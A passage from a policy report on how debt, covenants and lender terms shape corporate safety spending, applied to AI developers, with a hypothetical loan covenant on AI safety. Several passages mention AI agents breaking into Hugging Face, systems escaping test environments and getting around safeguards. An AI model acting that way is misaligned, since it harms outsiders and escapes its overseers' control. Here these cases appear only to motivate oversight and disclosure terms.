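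The third column is calculated from Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates and the average injury rate in their full sample. The last column gives their own figures, which scale each result up to a cash-flow change worth 14.6% of a company's assets. The tax holiday and the credit freeze changed cash by less than a third of that, so the larger percentages are extrapolations.

Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 19 companies. In the credit test, injuries at the affected companies were already following a different trend before the crisis, though the result mostly held when Cohn and Wardlaw matched companies more closely. But three unrelated events would be unlikely to produce the same result if money had no effect on safety. In the tax and oil tests, the extra cash also reduced injuries more at companies with more debt.

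In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They found supporting evidence in two events that cut cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are closer than workplace injuries to the harm an AI system might do, because they involve danger to customers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research on Chinese coal mines, where deaths rose with the owner's debt, and on airlines, where debt affected accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

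An older study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw objected that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each company with its own past. They also pointed out that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without committing a violation that an inspector would notice. An indebted company might well follow the rules that inspectors check while neglecting other safety measures.

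### Why safety spending shrinks

Companies pay for safety up front when they replace worn parts, train staff, and take broken machines out of use until they are repaired. Any savings come over several years, through fewer stoppages, lawsuits and injuries. Serious accidents are too rare for managers to show investors what any one precaution has saved.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents accident losses averaging 3 a year for five years. It is worth buying because it saves 15 in total. But if the company must repay a loan in two years, the precaution will have saved only 6 by then, so skipping it leaves the company 4 better off on average at repayment. Because accidents are rare but expensive, most companies that skip the precaution will have no accident before the loan is due. They will reach that date with 10 more than a careful rival, and their accounts will look healthier.

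Here the company may want safeguards but lack the cash for them. This differs from the problem the economist Stewart Myers described, where shareholders refuse to buy safeguards because lenders would collect the benefit. Wardlaw told the trade magazine *Canadian Occupational Safety*, in "Debt linked to workplace injuries", that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". A lender can sue over a missed payment, but nobody can sue over skipped training until someone gets hurt.

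Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP could easily have afforded the repair, so budget pressure at a single site can lead to skipped repairs even when the parent company is rich.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury costs a company about $99,000, much of it probably in the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. They advise treating that figure with caution. But if it is even roughly right, companies short of cash are cutting precautions that would have been worth paying for.

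### What lenders restrain

Lenders influence how much a troubled borrower invests. This influence is hard to measure because companies that breach a covenant usually have other problems, which might have made them cut back anyway. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) addressed this by comparing companies just on either side of a covenant's threshold. If a company must keep its short-term assets at 1.5 times its short-term debts or higher, a borrower at 1.49 is hardly weaker than one at 1.51. But only the first has given its lenders the right to demand repayment, so the lenders probably caused any sudden difference in behavior at the threshold.

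Chava and Roberts found that capital investment fell sharply after companies breached a covenant, mostly at companies whose lenders had more reason to distrust the managers or knew less about the business. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that breaches also led to fewer acquisitions, much less debt, more frequent changes of chief executive and more hiring of turnaround specialists. These changes happened well before any missed payment.

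Some lenders restrict investment before a borrower breaches a covenant. In *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009), 32% of the agreements between banks and US public companies explicitly limited capital spending, and lenders were more likely to add a limit as a borrower's credit got worse. Even incurrence covenants, which leave shareholders in control and only forbid certain steps, have a strong effect. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment dropped suddenly when companies triggered them.

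CoreWeave was an exception, since it kept growing quickly after its lenders waived its technical defaults in 2024. Its lenders may have considered this growth less risky than an ordinary company's expansion because the added chips had paying customers.

A company can cut spending without taking less risk, so researchers have also tested for risk shifting directly. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) studied oil and gas companies, which can drill exploratory wells in unproven ground or safer development wells in known fields. Exploratory wells were nearly six times as likely to fail. If shareholders of indebted companies take risks at their lenders' expense, these companies should explore more as they get closer to financial distress.

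Gilje studied changes in debt that oil and gas companies had not chosen, and found that the companies explored less and made less risky investments as they approached financial distress. The shift was most common at companies with bank loans, debt due soon and tight covenants, which suggests that lenders contributed to it. This is the best evidence that debt makes companies cautious, although economists have found other settings in which distressed companies take more risk.

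Debt can also make companies rush projects. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) studied 69 oil and gas companies and found that the heavily indebted ones completed projects early, even though this reduced what the projects would eventually earn. They did this most when they were about to renegotiate their loans, apparently because finished wells made better collateral. The early completions make the borrower look stronger to its lender despite the lost value.

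### Safety after a covenant breach

Recent work combines the two lines of research by studying what happens to safety when lenders gain control. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, applied Chava and Roberts' method to 2,049 US companies from 2000 to 2017. Safety regulators recorded 22% more violations at companies in the year after they breached a covenant. The increase was 25% among companies close to the covenant limit on either side.

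These are counts of regulators' enforcement actions, which depend partly on where inspectors choose to look, but Chatterjee and colleagues got a similar result using employers' own injury counts. The average company had only 0.31 violations a year, so a 22% rise is one extra violation a year for roughly every 14 companies.

The increase was concentrated at companies with a lot of debt or no credit rating, and there was no significant change where unions were strong. The increase at companies with a credit rating was also not significant, but the estimate was about two-thirds as large as for unrated companies and much less certain, so the difference doesn't show that a credit rating protects workers.

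Chatterjee and colleagues offer two explanations. Lenders may tighten credit, leaving less money for safety, or companies may cut staff to reassure them. Earlier research found that employment falls by about 10% in the year after a breach, which may leave the remaining workers with too much to do. Lenders can cause this without knowing anything about safety, by requiring lower costs and letting managers decide what to cut.

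Lenders can make a company's investments safer and its operations more dangerous at the same time. A lender can read about an acquisition or an exploratory well in the company's reports and limit it, but a skipped inspection shows up only as a lower cost, which is what the lender asked for. Ersahin, Irani and Le (2019) found in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* that after a covenant breach, companies cut most at their less productive sites and outside their main line of business. Those cuts may well be efficient, but a safety department brings in no revenue, so companies could also see it as a place to economize.

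*From debt breaches to employee safety*, by Hu, Li and colleagues, used the same kind of comparison but found that injuries fell substantially after companies broke their covenants. Injuries fell more when the bank itself had a good record with employees, took less risk and held considerable control over the borrower, and when workers had strong bargaining power. The two studies disagree about whether breaches harm workers on average, but agree that workers fare better when they can stand up for themselves. If Hu and colleagues are right, lenders can improve safety when they care about it, which makes the lender's attitude more important than the amount of debt.

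Research on pollution supports both sides. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) found that when a change in US monetary policy made it easier for some companies to raise money, their factories released fewer toxic chemicals and did more to prevent pollution. *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending* (Dai, Landsman and Peng, 2024) found that when a borrower got into trouble with the Environmental Protection Agency, its lenders' other borrowers then cut their toxic releases significantly, compared with companies that borrowed elsewhere. The lenders had evidently learned from the penalty what pollution could cost. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be lenders asking every developer about containment after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no public report describes them doing so.

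### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing borrowed heavily soon after a well-known safety failure. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and US regulators grounded the model for 20 months. Boeing was already short of revenue when the pandemic began. It arranged a bank loan of about $13.8 billion in February 2020, drew all of it the next month, and sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of April. Its total debt rose from about $27 billion at the end of 2019 to about $64 billion a year later.

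A design flaw had just cost Boeing many billions of dollars and Boeing badly needed to borrow, so this was when lenders would have been most likely to ask for promises about engineering. Boeing disclosed no covenant about testing, engineering staff or safety. The main bank covenants it described to shareholders limited secured borrowing, sale-and-leaseback deals and total debt relative to capital. Boeing also promised bond investors higher interest if rating agencies downgraded it to junk.

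Regulators, rather than lenders, set conditions on how Boeing built planes. After a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped Boeing from increasing production of the model. Slower production left Boeing with less cash to repay debt, and Moody's cut its rating to the lowest investment grade that April. If the rating agencies had then cut it to junk, Boeing would have had to pay more interest on its 2020 bonds. Lenders had protected themselves against a fall in Boeing's credit, which could result from slowing production for safety as well as from a crash.

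### How much applies to AI developers

These findings apply to developers that are short of cash. Of the four borrowing cases, xAI in mid-2025 is the closest match because it was borrowing at a high interest rate and spending far more than it earned. OpenAI has little bank debt, but it loses money and relies on others to keep funding it. The research on injuries and recalls suggests that debt at companies like these would reduce spending on safety before it made managers more careful.

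Anthropic has a large cash reserve and little ordinary debt, so it looks more like Rose's large airlines or the companies with little debt in Chatterjee and colleagues' sample. The evidence gives little reason to expect lenders to either reduce or protect safety spending at such companies. However, if Anthropic's revenue fell for long enough to use up its cash, its computing commitments would affect it much like the debts that came due during the 2008 credit freeze, when injuries rose.

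However, firms do not always become safer when they have more money. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied how safety at American metal mines changed with world metal prices. When prices jumped, mines had more money for safety, but injuries rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules, because each hour spent on precautions instead of digging now meant more lost profit. When mines received extra cash without any change in the value of their output, injuries fell.

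Frontier AI developers in 2026 resemble mines in a price boom. Demand for their products is high, and safety work competes with training and serving models for the same chips and staff. A large cash reserve lets a developer afford a pause, but the boom makes each week of pausing more expensive. If the balance is the same as in mining, the higher cost of pausing will outweigh the effect of the cash reserve.

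The finding about rushed oil wells may also apply to AI developers. A developer that is about to borrow or sell shares has a reason to finish a model beforehand, because investors can value a released product more easily than a promising one still in testing. A deadline for raising money is enough to create this pressure, even if the developer has little debt. Madsen's airline findings suggest that a developer just short of a revenue target would feel a similar pressure, and some of Google's funding for Anthropic can depend on such targets.

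There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to AI. Workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, so employers bear part of the cost of workplace injuries. People outside an AI developer who might be harmed by its systems have no wage to negotiate, so a developer that has cut its safety budget has less reason to restore it. The worst AI accidents would also be much rarer than workplace injuries, so it would take far longer to notice that a developer had become less careful.

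Researchers could study airlines and factories because airlines report their accidents and many American employers have to keep injury logs. No records as complete exist for AI developers, so lenders and everyone else would have trouble finding out whether debt was making a developer less safe.

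## Equator Principles loans and what a covenant on AI safety would need

The loan terms that Boeing disclosed concerned its finances, not how it designed planes. But many banks that finance mines, dams and pipelines require the borrower to limit pollution, consult people who live nearby and let outside experts check its work. A covenant on AI safety could adapt these requirements.

### How the Equator Principles work

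The Equator Principles are rules that banks voluntarily adopt for lending to large projects. Ten financial institutions launched them in 2003, partly in response to years of criticism from the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group. The current version, the Equator Principles (2020), covers project finance for projects that cost at least $10 million, as well as some large corporate loans for a single project. A loan goes through four steps:

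1. The bank puts the project in a category. Category A is for projects whose possible harm is significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B is for limited and mostly reversible harm, and Category C for little or none.
2. The borrower assesses the risks and writes a plan to manage them. If the project falls short of the required standards, the borrower and the bank agree on an action plan to close the gap.
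3. An independent consultant reviews this work for all Category A projects and some Category B ones. Outside experts also monitor these projects for the life of the loan.
4. In the loan contract, the borrower promises to obey environmental and social laws. In Categories A and B, it also promises to follow its plans and to report to the bank at least once a year.

If the borrower breaks one of these promises, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If the borrower is still in breach after an agreed grace period, the bank may choose to declare an event of default.

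The standards a borrower must meet under the Equator Principles depend on the country. In rich countries with strong regulation, including the United States, the borrower mainly has to obey local law, although the bank must also consider whether international standards would help with a project's particular risks. A covenant on AI safety modeled on this rule would add little in a country without AI safety laws.

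### Evidence on whether the promises work

The best evidence comes from ordinary corporate loans. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, examines four of the largest US banks, which adopted the Principles between 2003 and 2006. It compares changes in their loans with changes in loans at banks that adopted the Principles later or not at all.

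After the four banks adopted the Equator Principles, their loans were more likely to contain environmental covenants. These covenants required borrowers to disclose environmental problems, undergo outside audits, or clean up pollution. Lenders and borrowers were also more likely to renegotiate or end loans with these covenants, which suggests that the lenders enforced them. The borrowers' environmental performance improved, and they paid lower interest margins. *The impact of equator principles on project loans* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) also found that companies paid lower margins when they borrowed from adopting banks.

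The lower margins may reflect cleaner companies choosing banks that had adopted the Equator Principles. To test this, Amiram and colleagues looked separately at companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after it adopted the Principles, and still found lower margins. Self-selection is therefore a less likely explanation, but the result doesn't show how much the covenants themselves improved borrowers' conduct.

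The record on projects looks worse. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) summarizes the campaign group's research on 37 projects financed under the Principles in high-risk industries such as oil, mining and hydropower. At 24 of them, BankTrack could not find evidence of a process for consulting local people, a way for them to complain, or both, including 16 where it found evidence of neither. BankTrack is a critic of the banks, and a project might have a complaints process that outsiders can't find, though such a process would be of limited use to local people.

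Banks also need the borrower's consent to publish a project's name, so outsiders often can't check whether the bank enforced the loan's terms. *Banking on Sustainability*, an early study of the Principles, found that they had led some banks to reform but had the structural weaknesses of voluntary self-regulation.

Banks can also leave the Principles. Many did in 2024, particularly American ones, and the number of adopting institutions had fallen from 138 to 126 by June 2026. American banks and private credit funds supply much of the lending to AI companies, so the Principles may not apply to many of the largest loans.

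### What the Principles cover at data centers

Large data center loans increasingly resemble project finance, according to a report from the LMA, a trade association for the loan market. If the lender has adopted the Principles, they should therefore apply to these loans. They probably don't apply to loans for chips alone, which look more like asset finance. The Principles define asset finance as lending to buy equipment such as planes or ships, secured on that equipment. It is not among the five types of financing the Principles cover, though banks may choose to apply them to it.

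In May 2026, the organization behind the Equator Principles issued guidance on data centers, written by the engineering firm Arup. It covers energy, emissions, water, waste, noise and effects on local communities (Equator Principles, 2026). In one hypothetical example, a borrower builds a one-gigawatt campus in a dry region and leases it to a technology company. The bank puts the project in Category A, requires a full environmental and social assessment, and checks whether the lease provides for monitoring, audits and reports.

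The guidance discusses risks to privacy and free expression, but none of its headings concerns dangerous AI models. It leaves each bank to consider a data center's intended purpose case by case. It also notes that data center operators typically do not control how other companies use the digital services they host.

A lender could in principle extend its requirements to an AI developer by having duties written into the lease, as in the Arup example. CoreWeave's May 2025 contract with OpenAI shows the difficulty, since CoreWeave gave up the right to terminate the contract over unlawful use.

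Timing is another problem. According to the guidance, a bank has the most influence while the borrower is still choosing a site and design, and mostly monitors the project once it is operating. A developer trains its models after the data center opens, so a lender that wanted influence over them would need a covenant covering systems that did not exist when it signed the loan.

### Loans whose interest rate depends on a target

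In a sustainability-linked loan, the borrower and lender choose a target, such as lower emissions. The interest rate falls if the borrower meets the target or rises if it doesn't, but missing the target doesn't put the loan in default. The borrower can usually spend the money on anything.

Some data center companies already use these loans. AirTrunk, which operates in Asia and the Pacific, has taken out loans linked to emissions targets, according to *Green Finance in Tech*, an article on a trade website. Venkataraman (2026) described sustainable debt for data centers more broadly as "nascent but growing" in *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers*, a commentary from the rating agency Moody's.

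The adjustment is commonly 0.1 percentage points or less. If Anthropic drew its whole $15 billion bank line, 0.1 points would cost it $15 million a year, or about two hours of its third-quarter revenue, which would not persuade it to delay a model.

A larger adjustment might not be enough either, since the polluters that Ongena and colleagues studied did not cut their emissions when banks charged them more. Borrowers also help set the targets, so they can choose ones they expect to meet anyway. A developer could similarly accept a target for the number of safety tests it runs, which is easy to count but is weak evidence that the tests would find a dangerous flaw.

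### Why lenders care about aircraft maintenance

Lenders on aircraft and ships have a stronger reason to ask for safety. Aircraft loans usually require the borrower to follow an approved maintenance program, keep the aircraft certified as airworthy, and preserve its records. Ship loans usually require the owner to keep the vessel "in class", which means that a classification society (an organization that inspects ships) certifies that it meets technical standards.

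A badly maintained aircraft is worth less when the lender repossesses it, and one with missing records is hard to sell even if it is sound. So the lender protects passengers while protecting its collateral. The lender doesn't need to judge safety itself, because regulators and inspectors do that.

A lender could write a covenant for AI similar to the airworthiness covenant in an aircraft loan, but it would have less reason to enforce it, because AI chips keep their value whatever kind of model they trained. The lender would also have to find someone to do the inspecting, because frontier models have no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate that it could require.

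### Proposals to link AI financing to safety

*Lenders Beware*, a note from the American law firm Goulston & Storrs, comes close to proposing an AI safety covenant. It suggests that lenders consider requiring AI companies to maintain reasonable systems for governing AI and managing its risks. Lenders could also ask for reports on serious model failures, data incidents and regulators' inquiries, and for a statement that the borrower knows of no misuse of its models.

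The firm recommends these terms because weak oversight could disrupt the borrower's business or damage its reputation. A lender with those concerns would want to know about a failure that lost the company customers, but might not ask about a dangerous capability that had not yet caused trouble. The firm did not expect such terms to become standard soon. Some loans may already contain them without outsiders knowing, because private credit terms are confidential, as ArentFox Schiff notes.

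Another law firm, Sidley (2025), advised lenders to adapt financial covenants to AI companies' volatile revenue and hard-to-value assets. More flexible covenants would also make a developer less likely to breach its loan agreement during a safety pause, though Sidley was not writing about safety.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a special purpose vehicle, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the investors would lose their money, which would go towards the damage. The developer would pay a higher return if an independent index gave its safety practices a worse rating.

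Unlike ordinary lenders, these investors could lose their money even if the developer remained able to pay its debts, so they would have a reason to care about harm to outsiders. But the bonds work as insurance and would not finance chips. They would also be small at first. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and investors wanted a return of 10% to 14%, the bonds would cover $350 million to $500 million of damage. The upper figure is 2.5% of the $20 billion liability that Trout tested AI developers against.

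The reward for safety might be small too. Suppose a developer with $100 million of these bonds improved its safety rating enough to cut its payments from 14% to 10%. It would save $4 million a year, which is unlikely to outweigh the revenue from an earlier release. The proposal's larger benefit might be the audits and public disclosures that investors would need to price the bonds.

### An illustrative loan to a developer

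Suppose a group of banks lends $10 billion directly to an AI developer. The table lists four terms they might include in this hypothetical loan.

| Term | What the contract would require |
|---|---|
| Incident notice | The developer tells the lenders within three days if its AI system seriously harms people outside the company or breaks out of a test environment. Reporting an incident does not put the loan in default, but hiding one does. |
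| Outside audit | Before releasing a model more capable than its earlier ones, the developer lets an auditor approved by the lenders examine its tests and safeguards. The lenders receive a summary. |
| Safety framework | The developer follows the safety framework it has published. It may not weaken the framework during the loan unless the auditor agrees. |
| Protected pause | If the developer delays training or release over a safety concern that the auditor confirms, the resulting fall in revenue or cash cannot put the loan in default for six months. Interest and repayments stay due. |

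### Who would check

Lenders can read about a public incident in the news, as they could when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they would probably not find out about a near miss inside a developer unless an employee or auditor told them. The notice term therefore lets a developer report an incident without risking default. If reporting risked default, the developer would have a reason to describe incidents as minor, as some of the airlines that Rose studied may have done.

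The notice would also contain sensitive information, such as how a system got around its safeguards. Sending the details to every lender would be risky in a package like Vantage's, which had more than 50 lenders, so the full report might go only to the auditor.

The audit could follow the Equator Principles, under which banks rely on independent consultants for expertise they lack. AI Frontiers lists several organizations that could contribute to independent safety assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run the tests it claimed and fixed the problems it found, but not that the model was safe, because the tests might miss something. An auditor that wanted more work from the developer might be too lenient, which is a reason to let the lenders choose the auditor.

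The framework term would give lenders something definite to enforce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published such frameworks, which describe how the companies will test for severe risks, protect their models and control deployment. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) criticized these frameworks because developers write and enforce them themselves and nobody verifies compliance. A loan covenant could supply some of the missing verification and enforcement.

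A developer that knew its lenders would enforce its safety framework might write a weaker or vaguer one before it borrowed. Lenders could require minimum contents, such as tests for particular dangers and conditions that would stop a release, but they are poorly placed to decide what a good framework contains.

The auditor matters most for the protected pause, because a developer whose model was late for ordinary reasons could claim a safety concern to avoid a default. A developer that had found a real danger should still be able to stop at once, so the contract could let it pause immediately and give the auditor two weeks to confirm the concern.

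### Waivers and early repayment

A developer that wants to release a model before the audit is complete could ask the lenders for a waiver. They would probably agree, since lenders in the earlier release example gained 4.9 if the developer released the system instead of pausing. The contract could prevent this by requiring the auditor's consent too, or by making the developer publish every waiver, so that customers and regulators would at least know the lenders had agreed.

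Enforcing the covenant by demanding repayment could make the developer more dangerous. Suppose it has 130 in cash, owes 100 and spends 60 a year more than it earns. With the loan in place, its cash would last just over two years. Immediate repayment would leave it with 30, enough for six months, and it would quickly need new revenue or investors. Releasing a model is an obvious way to attract both. Chatterjee and colleagues found more workplace safety violations after companies broke ordinary covenants, even though most lenders do not call in their loans.

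Loan contracts, including CoreWeave's, often treat a borrower's default on another large debt as a default on the loan itself, so one safety breach might let every lender demand repayment. The four terms would need an exception from those clauses.

Milder penalties would suit a safety covenant better. After a grace period like the one in the Equator Principles, lenders could bar payments to shareholders, or raise the interest rate and put the extra money into an account that the developer could use only to fix the problem. On a $10 billion loan, one extra percentage point would add $100 million a year to that account. Lenders could also refuse to lend more, but this would bring back some of the cash shortage. If they began directing the developer's releases, they might become legally liable for the results, as lenders who took over polluting factories sometimes did.

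The protected pause avoids most of these difficulties because it removes a power lenders would otherwise have. It would not help a developer that ran out of money, since interest and repayments would still be due. It also would not bind suppliers, whose contracts may contain revenue targets, as some of Anthropic's appear to. The developer would need a similar clause in each important contract.

### Why lenders and developers might agree

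Lenders might charge little for the protected pause. If there were a 5% chance each year that the developer used it, and waiting cost the lenders an average of 2% of the loan, they would need 0.1 percentage points of extra interest to break even, or $10 million a year on $10 billion. A developer that took safety seriously might gladly pay that to be able to pause. But lenders would charge the least to a rich developer, which could probably afford to pause anyway. They would charge much more, or refuse, if a pause would leave the developer worth less than its debts.

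Some lenders also have a financial reason to want the other terms. Pension funds and life insurers increasingly hold the bonds that finance AI data centers, according to Trellis, a publication about sustainable business. A large AI disaster could damage their other investments, which are spread throughout the economy.

In the release example, the lenders together gain 4.9 if the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would do 100,000 of harm to outsiders. A pension fund that holds 1% of the loan gains 0.049. If its other investments would bear more than 49 of the harm (0.049%), the fund's expected loss from the release exceeds its gain, and it should want the developer to pause. This is a good argument for safety covenants because it does not require lenders to act against their own interests. But pension funds often invest through managers whose job is to earn a return on one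 portfolio, not to protect the fund's other investments.

Developers could benefit from lower interest as well. Amiram and colleagues argue that strict environmental terms let a careful company prove its good intentions, since a careless one would find the same terms expensive. An AI developer might accept an audit for this reason. But the lower rates in their study reflected a reduction in risks that could cost lenders money, such as cleanup bills, so a lender might offer little discount for reducing harm to other people.

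A developer with many willing lenders could refuse a safety covenant. *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (Hwang, Nili and McClane, 2024) describes how loan covenants have become fewer and weaker over the past decade, and loans with very few covenants have become dominant. Even when credit is scarce, as it was in late 2026, a lender that insisted on safety terms might have to accept a lower yield or weaker guarantees, or lose the deal to a competitor.

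Common rules can reduce this problem, because a borrower gains less by changing banks if most banks set the same terms. Amiram and colleagues credit the Equator Principles with partly doing this. But competition law limits how far banks can coordinate. According to the Equator Principles website, members should set their terms independently and not organize a collective boycott of any client. The departure of American banks also shows how easily a voluntary standard can lose members. A government could instead require all lenders to include the terms, but it could also regulate the developers directly.

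### Which company signs the promise

A covenant works only if the company that signs it can carry it out. The example loan goes to the developer, which can report incidents, give an auditor access and delay a release. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns chips or a building can't do any of this, and can at most promise to include similar duties in its lease to the developer.

Enforcing those duties would hurt the SPV's lenders. If the developer skipped an audit, the SPV's strongest remedy would be to end the lease, but that would also end the rent that repays its loan. Unless another tenant was ready to take over the chips, the lenders would probably rather ignore the missed audit. A promise from the developer directly to the lenders, with a fixed payment for each breach, would avoid this problem because the developer could keep the chips and continue paying rent.

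In a corporate group, a safety covenant has to cover the subsidiary that builds the AI models. SpaceX sold its June 2026 bonds in its own name, so one in those bonds would have had to apply to xAI's models as well as to SpaceX's own conduct. Bonds are also less suited to such covenants because their many holders change often and cannot easily negotiate a waiver or judge an audit.

A bank credit line to the developer, such as Anthropic's, suits these terms better because a small group of banks deals with the company directly. But lenders can't demand early repayment of money the developer hasn't borrowed, and Anthropic's line was still unused at the end of September 2026. If Anthropic had broken a safety covenant in that contract, the banks could have refused to lend, but Anthropic had a large cash reserve and might not have needed the money.
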